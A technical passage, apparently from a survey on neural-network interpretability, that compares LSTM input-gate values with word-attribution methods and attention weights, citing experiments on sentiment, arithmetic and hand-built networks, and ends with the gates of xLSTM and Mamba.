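The two-cell ranking example shows what clamping could add. The query's vector is (1, 0) and the title's cell states are (0.60, 0). The last word, "discount", has an input gate of 0.10, and its candidate affects only the second cell.

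| Candidate for "discount" | Score with gate at 0 | Score with gate at 0.10 | Score with gate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.600 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |

Closing the gate measures how much the word's own write affected the score, and opening it measures how much the gate's suppression affected the score. In the first row, the low gate prevents a large fall in the score. In the second, the candidate is so small that the gate has little effect on the score, yet a heat map would show 0.10 for both.

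Retraining could hide this difference. A new network trained without an input gate could learn a candidate of 0.09 instead of 0.90 in the first row, which would bring the score back to 0.986. The title would rank as before, so the ranking would not show that the old network needed its gate to limit the effect of "discount".

Clamping a gate to 1 may produce cell states that the network never encountered in training. In the first row, the second cell would reach 0.90, while the scale for the bathtub title's cell states is marked only up to 0.3. A milder version would give "discount" the gate values that the same cells have at "hotel", which are within the range the network normally uses.

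## Gate readings set against word-attribution methods

Clamping measures what one gate does at one word, but someone looking at a picture of gate values usually wants to know how much each word contributed to the output. Attribution methods try to measure this by assigning each word a number. In most of them the number can be positive or negative, so a word can count for or against the result, whereas a gate value is never negative.

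Between 2017 and 2019, researchers developed or adapted four such methods for LSTMs. All four use gate values in their calculations, but not as measures of a word's importance. The researchers tested the methods mainly on sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a review is positive or negative. Such a classifier has a vector of weights, a, for each class and picks the class with the highest score, a · y(T). In a ranking model, the query's vector would take the place of a, at least in the numerator of the cosine.

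### Splitting the output word by word

Murdoch and Szlam warn that raw activations often do not show which inputs matter. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) adds that it is unclear how the cells combine to produce the prediction. Both papers argue these points without measuring how well raw gate values would do as explanations.

Murdoch and Szlam's own method follows the memory through to the class score:

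exp(a · y(T)) = Π_t exp(a · [o(T) × (tanh(c(t)) − tanh(c(t−1)))])

The differences in tanh(c) between successive words add up to tanh(c(T)), and the exponential turns this sum into a product with one factor per word. A factor above 1 raises the class score, and one below 1 lowers it. For example, a network might have one cell, a class weight of 2 and a final output gate of 0.5. If the first word raises the cell state from 0 to 0.50 and the second lowers it to 0.30, their factors are 1.59 and 0.84. The product, 1.34, is the exponential of the class score.

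The version that multiplies in later forget gates found better phrases in long reviews. Murdoch and Szlam also chose phrases by gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to a word's vector, and this worked much worse. On Yelp reviews, the phrase classifier was correct 65.0% of the time with gradients, compared with 86.5% for the forget-gate version and 95.3% for the LSTM itself. On the film questions, the figures were 57.4%, 74.3% and 80.1%. These accuracies are measured against the true answers, not the LSTM's, so a method could score well by finding phrases that signal sentiment in general, even if the LSTM relied on others.

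Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, start from the outputs instead of the cell states. Their method, REAT, treats each output as a fraction α of the previous output plus something new from the current word. A word's share is what it added, reduced by all the later fractions:

share(t) = a · [(y(t) − α(t) × y(t−1)) × α(t+1) × … × α(T)]

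For an LSTM, they set α(t) = f(t) × o(t) / o(t−1). This is an approximation, because it ignores the tanh between the cell state and the output.

The 2015 ranking model has no forget gates, so α(t) is simply o(t) / o(t−1). The later fractions then multiply to o(T) / o(t), and since y(t) / o(t) equals tanh(c(t)), the share becomes

share(t) = a · [o(T) × (tanh(c(t)) − tanh(c(t−1)))]

This is the exponent in Murdoch and Szlam's formula, and their two versions are also identical when there are no forget gates. For small cell states, the share is close to a · [o(T) × i(t) × g(t)]. In this model, all three formulas therefore score a word by what it writes to the cell, scaled by the final output gate and by the vector it is compared with.

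Du and colleagues also describe a simpler variant, which they reject. It scores a word by the change in output, y(t) − y(t−1), and so assumes that everything from earlier words carries over unchanged. Palangi's group used the same change to count keywords.

To compare the methods, Du and colleagues took 142 film-review texts, each with two parts joined by "but". For each method, they deleted the part with the higher attribution and measured how far the predicted probability fell. A larger fall means the method found the part the network depended on more. One method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the given text.

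| Method | Mean fall in probability, LSTM |
|---|---|
| REAT | 0.318 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.253 |
| Gradient | 0.243 |
| Change in output | 0.207 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 |
| LIME | 0.188 |

The change in output performs considerably worse than REAT, which is another reason to distrust the 2015 keyword counts. But the sample is small, and Du and colleagues don't report a figure for picking one of the two parts at random.

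A separate test measured how often a method scored a positive adjective above a negative one in the same text. REAT did so for 89.7% of 78 film-review texts with the LSTM. This tests plausibility, because a network that misread an adjective ought to get an implausible attribution. In one of the paper's examples, an LSTM was 99.97% sure that a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" was negative, and REAT traced the mistake to "terribly".

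### Separating a word from its context

The methods above credit a word with everything that happens when the LSTM reads it, including effects that depend on earlier words. Murdoch and colleagues' contextual decomposition separates out those effects by splitting every cell state and output into a part that comes only from a chosen word or phrase and a remainder that involves anything else.

The method first divides the input to each gate and candidate among the phrase, the other words and the bias b. A contribution's effect depends on when it is added, so the method averages over all possible orders. For example, two writes of 0.8 passed through a tanh would each receive 0.46.

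The method then multiplies the gate by the candidate, term by term. A product goes to the phrase if it contains only the phrase's contributions, or one of these and a constant. All other products go to the remainder. Suppose that "discount" has an input gate of 0.10 and a candidate of 0.90, made up as follows:

| | Constant | "discount" | Earlier words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
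| Candidate | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The word's own part of the write is (0.40 + 0.20) × 0.70 = 0.42 and the remainder is −0.33, which add up to 0.09. A gate picture would show only the 0.10, and it would look the same if the whole 0.10 came from the word and the constant. The decomposition shows that "discount" raised its own gate and that the earlier words lowered it.

The calculation repeats this at every word and carries both parts forward through the forget gates. It leaves the output gates undivided because Murdoch and colleagues found that dividing them did not improve the results.

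They first compared the word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a much simpler model that gives each word one fixed weight. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp reviews, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and between 0.34 and 0.56 for the other methods. The LSTM classified 87.2% of the film reviews correctly and the regression 83.2%, so the two models must treat some texts differently. A high correlation is therefore reassuring but does not prove that the scores are faithful to the LSTM.

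In the phrase "used to be my favorite", the other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative because the phrase as a whole is negative. Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. This reading is more sensible, but it is only plausible until someone tests it on the network.

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds on the method, cautions that it only approximates a word's impact. Dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words is another source of error.

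### Dividing the credit between gate and candidate

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called relevance, and distributes it backwards layer by layer until it reaches the words. Each step passes on as much relevance as it receives, apart from what the constants absorb.

Where the network adds up weighted inputs, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If a candidate's input of 1.47 is the sum of 1.20 from the current word, 0.37 from the previous output and −0.10 from the constant, a relevance of 0.090 splits into 0.073, 0.023 and −0.006. The previous output's share, 0.023, continues backwards to the earlier words.

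When the network multiplies a gate by a candidate, there is no such natural way to divide the relevance between them. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) introduced the rule now known as signal-take-all, which assigns all the relevance to the candidate and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. One divides the relevance equally, and the other two divide it according to the values before the sigmoid and tanh, using either signed or absolute values.

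For a gate of 0.10 and a candidate of 0.90, these values are −2.20 and 1.47. If the product's relevance is 0.090, the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | To the gate | To the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0.090 |
| Equal halves | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| By absolute size | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| In proportion, with signs | 0.273 | −0.183 |

The proportional rule gives the gate three times the available relevance and counts a positive candidate against the result. The two inputs nearly cancel, so dividing by their sum inflates both shares. Any gate below 0.5 has a negative input, so near-cancellation can easily happen in a model with gates as low as those for the bathtub title.

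Signal-take-all assigns the whole product of the gate and the candidate to the candidate. A word with a gate of 0.10 and a candidate of 0.90 therefore gets the same result, 0.09, as a word with a gate of 0.90 and a candidate of 0.10. A heat map of the gates would show the second word as nine times as important as the first.

Arras and colleagues support the rule with a first-order approximation of the product around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the candidate must be zero at that point, and the approximation therefore has no term for the gate. The approximation is exact only if the candidate has no tanh. In the example, it assigns the candidate 0.10 × 1.47 = 0.147, while the actual product is 0.09.

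They then tested the rules by deleting words. The network was a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with an accuracy of 46.3%. They removed up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences that were at least ten words long. If the network had classified a sentence correctly, they removed the words with the highest relevance first, which should make accuracy fall quickly. If it had classified the sentence incorrectly, they started with the words with the lowest relevance, which should make accuracy rise.

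Signal-take-all, contextual decomposition and occlusion did about equally well on the correctly classified sentences. Occlusion's success is unsurprising, because it scores a word by how much the output changes when the word's vector is set to zero, which is almost the same thing the test measures. Gradient × input came next, followed by the plain gradient. The three other LRP rules were hardly better than random removal. On the misclassified sentences, the plain gradient was worse than random. The version in this test squares the derivatives, so it can identify words that hardly matter but not words that count against a class.

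A second test used addition, where the correct attribution is known. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with one memory cell, to add two marked numbers in a longer sequence. The relevance assigned to those two numbers should rise and fall with their values, and all other positions should receive none.

| Method | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
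|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.92% |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.82% |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.68% |
| LRP, equal halves | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54.09% |
| LRP, in proportion | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18.14% |
| LRP, by absolute size | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18.01% |

The test sequences had 13 or 14 positions, so spreading the relevance evenly would put about 15% of it on the two numbers. Two of the rules that assign some of the relevance to the gate barely improve on that.

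Subtraction is harder because the network has to store which number came first. Only signal-take-all and gradient × input passed. Occlusion assigned just 25% of its relevance to the two numbers, and contextual decomposition also failed. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) suggests that occlusion fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two numbers, and that contextual decomposition fails because its approximation is inaccurate when gates are nearly saturated.

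Signal-take-all, which gives the gates no credit, did less well on these sums when the LSTM had more cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers, in which case the gates should get some credit. The same problem could affect a ranking model with 32 cells.

The mistake shows up in a small game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward, and it learned to open an input gate once the player had the moneybag and to count the coins from then on. Signal-take-all assigned all the relevance to the coins and none to the moneybag. Dividing the relevance equally or in proportion gave the moneybag a share, although some relevance was lost in the cell. A deletion test would have identified the moneybag at once, because the reward would have been zero without it.

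A word in a page title could play the same role. If "hotels" mattered mainly because it opened the gates for "shanghai", signal-take-all would assign the relevance to "shanghai" rather than "hotels".

### Networks with known workings

When an attribution for a trained network looks wrong, either the method or the network may be at fault. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this ambiguity by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand so that each solves its task perfectly.

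One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. It adds a fixed amount to its only cell for each a and subtracts the same amount for each b, with every gate open. Two others check whether a string of the letters a to d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The string "aacb" qualifies because an a comes before the b. One of these two networks uses counters, and the other tracks which of several states it is in. The fourth network predicts the next closing bracket.

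Hao tested occlusion, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and LRP with signal-take-all, but not contextual decomposition. Only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully met expectations, and they did so only on the counting task. On that task, the plain gradient gave every letter a score of zero because its positive and negative components cancelled. LRP gave zero to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's.

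The counter network's output on "acb" depends on both the a and the b, but LRP assigned relevance only to the b. The a matters because it opens the input gate of the cell that counts later b's, and the signal-take-all rule passes no relevance back through gates. This is the same as the moneybag problem, but here every weight in the network is known.

In the state-tracking network, the forget gates clear the memory at each letter, so earlier letters can influence the answer only through the input gates. LRP, the plain gradient and gradient × input all credited only the last letter. On the bracket task, LRP found the matching bracket, but all three gradient methods gave only zeros because the candidate values were saturated, or so close to −1 or 1 that a small change in the input has practically no effect.

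Hao also ran a deletion test on the two networks for letter pairs. For each of 100 random strings containing at least one of the pairs, a program repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | State-tracking network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
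| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

The two networks agree on every string, but integrated gradients performs nearly optimally on one and about as well as random deletion on the other. Hao concludes that we should be sceptical of attribution heat maps because nobody can tell beforehand which kind of computation a trained network performs.

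### Gradients that fade with distance

Gradients also work especially poorly for early words. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that the gradient for an early input shrinks at each later forget gate, much as the input's weight in the cell state does. If every forget gate is 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient remains after 50 steps.

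Gradient maps were tested on artificial sequences of 100 steps, in which only certain steps carried information about the class. When the informative steps were in the middle, from 30 to 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly. It must have used those steps, but the overlap between the gradient map and the informative features was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the informative steps were at the end, the overlap was 0.019, still poor. When they were at the beginning, accuracy was only 53.4%, close to guessing, so low importance for those steps may be correct.

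Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans of people performing tasks and then resting. A network given only the scans from rest periods could not tell the tasks apart, yet over 70% of the top tenth of features, ranked by the LSTM's gradients, came from rest. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features picked out by a modified network with direct access to earlier inputs lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

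This kind of fading should matter less for the 2015 ranking model, where no forget gates shrink the gradient along the cell state and a title has about nine words. Gradients can also be small because a network is saturated. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports an LSTM language model whose gradients were too small to make sense of. In one example, integrated gradients attributed the prediction of "than" to the preceding "more", while the plain gradient gave "more" a slightly negative score.

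### Raw gates as an untested method

None of these comparisons includes raw input-gate values, and there seems to be no published study that does. The poor results of the LRP rules that give gates a share of the relevance don't show how well raw gate values would do, because those rules pass relevance back through the gates' inputs and do not rank words by how open the gates are.

Hao's formulas determine what the gates would show in three of the hand-built networks. In the counting network, every gate is open at every letter. This correctly reflects that all letters matter equally, but it cannot show that a's and b's count in opposite directions. In the state-tracking network, exactly four input gates are open at every letter, so the mean gate activation is the same throughout the string.

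The counter network has seven cells. For "acb", four input gates are open at the a, five at the c and six at the b. The number rises because each new letter opens the gates for pairs that it could begin. The c doesn't affect the answer, but more gates are open there than at the a, which is essential to the answer. These networks are artificial, and the gates of a trained ranking model may be a better guide to which inputs matter. But they prove that an LSTM can solve a task perfectly even when its average gate values are a poor guide to which inputs mattered.

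A straightforward test of gates on the ranking model would be to rank the words of many titles by their mean input gate, delete the lowest-ranked words first, and compare the changes in score with those from random deletion and from ranking by share(t).

### Disagreement and unnatural text

Attribution methods contradict one another partly because they measure different things. Occlusion measures what happens without a word, while signal-take-all traces the content that entered the memory. The moneybag matters under occlusion but not under signal-take-all, and both results are correct. One could still object to using methods that disagree to correct the gate pictures, but the claim that "discount" does not affect the similarity is about what happens without the word, so no attribution method is needed to settle it.

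Other disagreements are plain errors, such as the proportional rule's failure to find two numbers in a sum. Tests with known answers can expose these errors and justify discarding some methods. But as Arras and colleagues point out, a method that passes such a test may still fail on a larger network.

Deletion can also mislead, because a sentence with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Du and colleagues found that removing irrelevant words sometimes lowered the probability sharply because it broke the grammar, so they deleted whole parts of a text. Arras and colleagues compared their results with random deletion, which also breaks sentences, and got similar results when they replaced a word's vector with zeros. Hao's letter strings avoid the problem because every shortened string is still a valid input.

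Page titles are more like the letter strings than like film reviews. The hotel title is little more than a list, and removing "accommodation" leaves "shanghai hotels hotel in shanghai discount and reservation", which is no less natural than the original.

Repetition is a more serious problem for this title. In the counter network, occlusion gives both a's in "aacb" a score of zero because either one is enough. Deleting one "shanghai" could likewise leave the score almost unchanged, although the model would rank the page much lower if both were deleted. The same could be true of "discount" and "reservation" if the model treats them as near-synonyms. Deleting the three suppressed words one at a time, in pairs and all together would take only seven runs and reveal such substitutes.

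Researchers still use these attribution methods with current architectures. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses gradient, gradient × input, integrated-gradient and erasure scores to measure how much each word contributes to a language model's next-word prediction, and relates the scores to brain activity. A close match would be an interesting finding about people, but it would not show that the scores are faithful to the language model. Testing faithfulness still requires changing the model's input or internal values and measuring the effect.

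## Gates compared with attention weights

Researchers have already run such tests on attention weights, which people plot over the words of a text and interpret much as they interpret gates. An attention layer gives each word a weight, scales the weights so that they add up to 1, and uses them to average the words' vectors. In the classifiers at the centre of the dispute, the layer sits on top of a bidirectional LSTM:

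text vector = Σ_t α(t) × h(t)

Here h(t) is the LSTM's output at word t, and α(t) is the word's attention weight. The classifier predicts from the text vector.

### Two kinds of weighted sum

Levy and colleagues call the LSTM's memory a "cousin" of attention, because each cell also adds up the words' contributions with weights. They describe three differences:

| | Attention | LSTM cell |
|---|---|---|
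| Weights for each word | One, or one per attention head | One per cell |
| Total of the weights | Always 1 | Anything up to the number of words |
| Effect of distance | None built in | A weight can only shrink as more words arrive |

Attention weights sum to 1, so a reader can judge each one against an equal share. In a nine-word title, a weight of 0.05 is less than half the equal share of 0.11, so some other word must have more than 0.11. A gate value of 0.10 has no such benchmark because gate values have no fixed total. In the bathtub title, which has ten positions and gates between about 0.10 and 0.22, the gate values in any one cell add up to between about 1.0 and 2.2.

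The attention layer in these classifiers assigns its weights after the LSTM has processed the whole text. A one-directional LSTM, however, computes the input gate for "accommodation" before it processes "discount", so the gate cannot reflect a comparison between the two words.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table gives the means for some of their tasks, with a range where they reported each class separately.

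| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball messages | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Entailment between sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

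In the last column, a simple layer that treats each word separately replaces the LSTM, and agreement is much better. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into every h(t), so a weight on h(t) is not really a weight on word t.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are also imperfect measures, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to a rank correlation. But gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, and noise should have affected the correlation between gradients and deletion too.

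The same test would be easy to run on the ranking model by correlating, over many titles, the mean input gate at each title word with the change in the cosine when that word is deleted. Jain and Wallace tested only the attention weights, although their models also contained input gates. The gate values have no fixed total, but this does not matter here because Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the words. But each word has 32 gate values, so a poor correlation for their mean could result from the averaging.

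Gates might do somewhat better than attention on this test, because the candidate at a word contains information from earlier words but not later ones, while each h(t) in a bidirectional LSTM can contain both. But the gate's value does not reflect the candidate's size or sign.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained models 100 times for each text, keeping every h(t) fixed, and took the median change in the prediction. In many texts, the prediction hardly changed even though one word originally had a large weight.

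They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured this difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In a negative film review, for example, the original weights highlighted "waste", but a set that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction.

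The exception was patients with diabetes, for whom moving the attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the record indicate the diagnosis.

To shuffle gates in the ranking model, one could hold the candidates and final output gates fixed, exchange each cell's input-gate values among the nine words of a title, and recompute the score. The search for adversarial weights is harder to apply to gates because they have no fixed total. If the query's vector is (1, 0), the title's cell states are (0.30, 0.10), and the output gates are equal, the score is 0.946. Halving every input gate halves both cell states but only changes the score to 0.948, because the cosine ignores the length of the vector. The halved gates could be treated as a very different set in such a search, although they rank the words in the same order. A fair test would have to fix each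 cell's total or compare only the words' ranking by gate value.

Of the gate experiments described earlier, rounding the gate weights of a translation network is the closest to this test, but it also changed the forget gates.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace's search had too much freedom. It chose new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained attention layer could produce them. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to preserve a single prediction. This objection would be even stronger for gates, because with 32 cells even the nine-word hotel title has 288 gate values and one score.

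### Erasing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero instead of moving them, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their texts were questions sorted by topic and reviews sorted by rating, with five or ten classes.

Erasing the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. In the few cases where it did not, the two weights tended to be close in size. But in the hierarchical LSTM-type models, which weigh whole sentences in the final layer, erasing either weight left the decision unchanged in 84% to 90% of texts.

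They then erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention usually beat random order, but ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often did better. In all 16 models with an encoder (a layer that mixes in neighbouring words), the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Without an encoder, the decision changed after far fewer erasures, and attention was about as good as the gradient. This supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixed information.

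For the ranking model, the test would set all 32 input gates at a word to zero. The remaining gates would not need rescaling, because gates do not sum to a fixed total. Serrano and Smith rescaled to keep the text vector from shrinking in a way that did not occur in the classifier's training, but shrinking a vector does not change its cosine. The ranking model produces a score rather than a decision, so the equivalent of a flipped decision would be the title falling below a competing title for the same query.

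Their best ranking was often by the attention weight multiplied by its gradient. For an input gate, this product is the five-factor expression for a word's direct effect on the score. Ghaeini and colleagues plotted the gradients for gates but did not erase gates in order. Lakretz and colleagues erased parts of a trained LSTM, but they removed whole cells for the entire sentence rather than one word's input gates.

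### Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining them with equal weights on all words. They also used the weights from the ordinary models in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

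| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
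| Simple network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, giving every word equal attention weight lowered the LSTM's score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks. We learn little about attention by shuffling weights that a model does not need.

The equivalent test for gates is to train a network whose input gates are constant. Greff's group did this for speech, handwriting and music, and Qian's group did it for a small language model, but neither studied ranking. If a ranking model did just as well with constant gates, it would be hard to argue that the gate pattern at "discount" is important to how the model ranks pages.

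In the simple network, the LSTM's attention weights worked better than the weights the network learned on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention captures something about word importance that does not depend on one model. A similar test could use the mean gate at each title word to weight the words in a formula such as BM25. Better rankings would show that the gates contain useful information about words, but not that the LSTM's own score depends on them in the same way. The speech study that found phoneme boundaries from gate signals also used gate values outside the network.

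Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. The attention weights for short film reviews were stable, but those for patients without diabetes varied a lot. Some disagreement between sets of weights is therefore normal, even without an adversary. Comparing gates this way takes an extra step, because cell 12 in one network does not correspond to cell 12 in another. The study of 20 language models solved this problem by identifying number cells from their effect on the verb.

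Finally, they trained a complete adversarial model for each task, with a loss that rewards matching the original model's predictions and penalizes matching its attention weights. The adversarial models had F1 scores as good as the originals, while their attention weights diverged from the originals by 0.41 to 0.51. A consistently trained model can therefore have very different weights, though the divergences are smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search. The adversarial weights in the table came from a more extreme version and were poor guides for the simple network except on anaemia.

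*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) questions how much such an adversary can show. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so training may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. If so, failing to find very different weights would be weak evidence that the originals are unique.

A gate adversary would be a second ranking network that gives the same scores as the first but with different gate values. It should be easy to train, since larger candidate values can offset lower gate values. The translation networks with ordinary and nearly binary gates are already close to being such a pair, but they were not required to agree on each sentence.

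### What the explanation is for

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. If a plausible account is enough, another set of weights does not refute the first, and people have to judge which accounts are convincing. If the explanation must be faithful to the model, they accept that alternative weights are a serious problem, and they caution against treating attention as the one true account.

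The claim that three words in the hotel title do not affect the similarity needs the stricter kind of explanation. Showing that the gates are a reasonable guide to unimportant words would not be enough.

Later work suggests the answer also depends on the task. According to *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), attention over a single text is mathematically a kind of gating, and its weights do not reflect the reasons for a prediction. Attention is not equivalent to gating when the weights also depend on a second text. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports the 2019 paper's finding that, on tasks with two texts, attention agrees with other importance measures and with human judgement.

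The 2015 ranking model compares two texts, but the gates in each of its networks depend on only one. This is a disadvantage when using the title network's gates to explain which words the model discounts. The gates in Wang and Jiang's match-LSTM depend on both texts.

The evidence for the division is mixed. In its favour, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the adversarial training to produce different weights for question answering or inference. But the correlations Jain and Wallace found were no better for entailment than for several single-text tasks, and were worse for questions about news articles.

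Attention can also fail to distinguish a language model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines how a language model behaves when told not to use a certain word. In the group where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The study describes attention as a routing signal, which does not directly indicate what information the model uses. An input gate is also a routing signal in this sense.

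### Exponential gates in xLSTM

LSTMs have returned in a larger form, with gates that need a different interpretation. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, wanted a cell that could revise what it had stored when something better came along. They therefore replaced the input gate's sigmoid with an exponential, so the gate can take any positive value. To keep the output under control, the cell also maintains a normalizer, n. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the rules for the simpler of the two versions, here with g for the candidate:

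c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

n(t) = f(t) × n(t−1) + i(t)

y(t) = o(t) × c(t) / n(t)

The normalizer n sums the weights that the cell state c applies to the candidates, so c/n is a weighted average. If three words have input gates of 2, 1 and 20 and the forget gates equal 1, their shares are 9%, 4% and 87%. Multiplying all three input gates by ten leaves these shares unchanged. A gate value of 2, which is impossible in an ordinary LSTM, is therefore low in this example, and a value of 0.1 would be high if the others were 0.01.

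With forget gates of 1, the shares are exactly those that attention's usual formula would give, since both divide an exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. Each cell then has something like its own attention weights, with a fixed total. A word's share can still fall as the network processes later words. In the example, the first word had 67% of the total until the network processed the third.

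A researcher who plots these gates also has to record the right variable. Exponentials can overflow, so the program stores a stabilized gate, which is the original gate divided by the largest weight so far. For gates of 2, 1 and 20, the stabilized values are 1, 0.5 and 1. The first and last words look equal, although their final shares are 9% and 87%. The output is still correct because the normalizer cancels the stabilizer, as *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) shows for the other version of the cell. The same paper describes a variant with a sigmoid input gate, whose values again lie between 0 and 1.

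The other version, called mLSTM, stores a matrix instead of a single number. For each word, it stores a value vector with a key vector, and a later query vector retrieves the values whose keys match it. A word with a low input gate can therefore still dominate the output if its key matches the query much better than the other words' keys. The normalizer has a lower limit, typically 1. When the sum of the weights falls below this limit, the cell divides by the limit instead, so the absolute size of the gates matters again.

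### The step size in Mamba

Mamba is a recurrent design of 2023 that belongs to the family of state space models. It has no component called an input gate, but it computes a step size, Δ, from the current input. For one entry of its memory, h, the rule is

h(t) = exp(Δ(t) × A) × h(t−1) + B̄(t) × x(t)

where A is a learned negative number and B̄ grows with the step. As *SSM-CGM* (2025) explains, the step changes both how much old memory survives and how much of the input enters.

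*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives the exact formula for B̄. In the simplest case, with A = −1 and an input weight of 1, it reduces to 1 − exp(−Δ), where Δ is the step. A step of 0.1 keeps 90% of the memory and adds 10% of the new input, while a step of 2 keeps 14% and adds 86%. The shares kept and added are the tied gates of an LSTM. Mamba computes Δ as log(1 + exp(s)) from a number s, so the share of new input is σ(s), an ordinary sigmoid gate. A small step, like a low tied gate, may therefore mean only that the memory is worth protecting.

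In a real Mamba model, the input weight also depends on the input and can be negative, so the step alone does not determine the write. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, expand the recurrence in the same way as Levy's group did for the LSTM. The influence of word j on the output at word k becomes

weight(k, j) = C(k) × [product of the decay factors from j+1 to k] × B̄(j)

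where C(k) controls what the model takes out of its memory. Unlike a plot of Δ, this weight includes both the later decay and the final readout. Ali and colleagues call it hidden attention, but it has no fixed total and can be negative. *SEMA* (2025) adds that these weights do not thin out as a text gets longer, whereas ordinary attention has to divide its total among more words.

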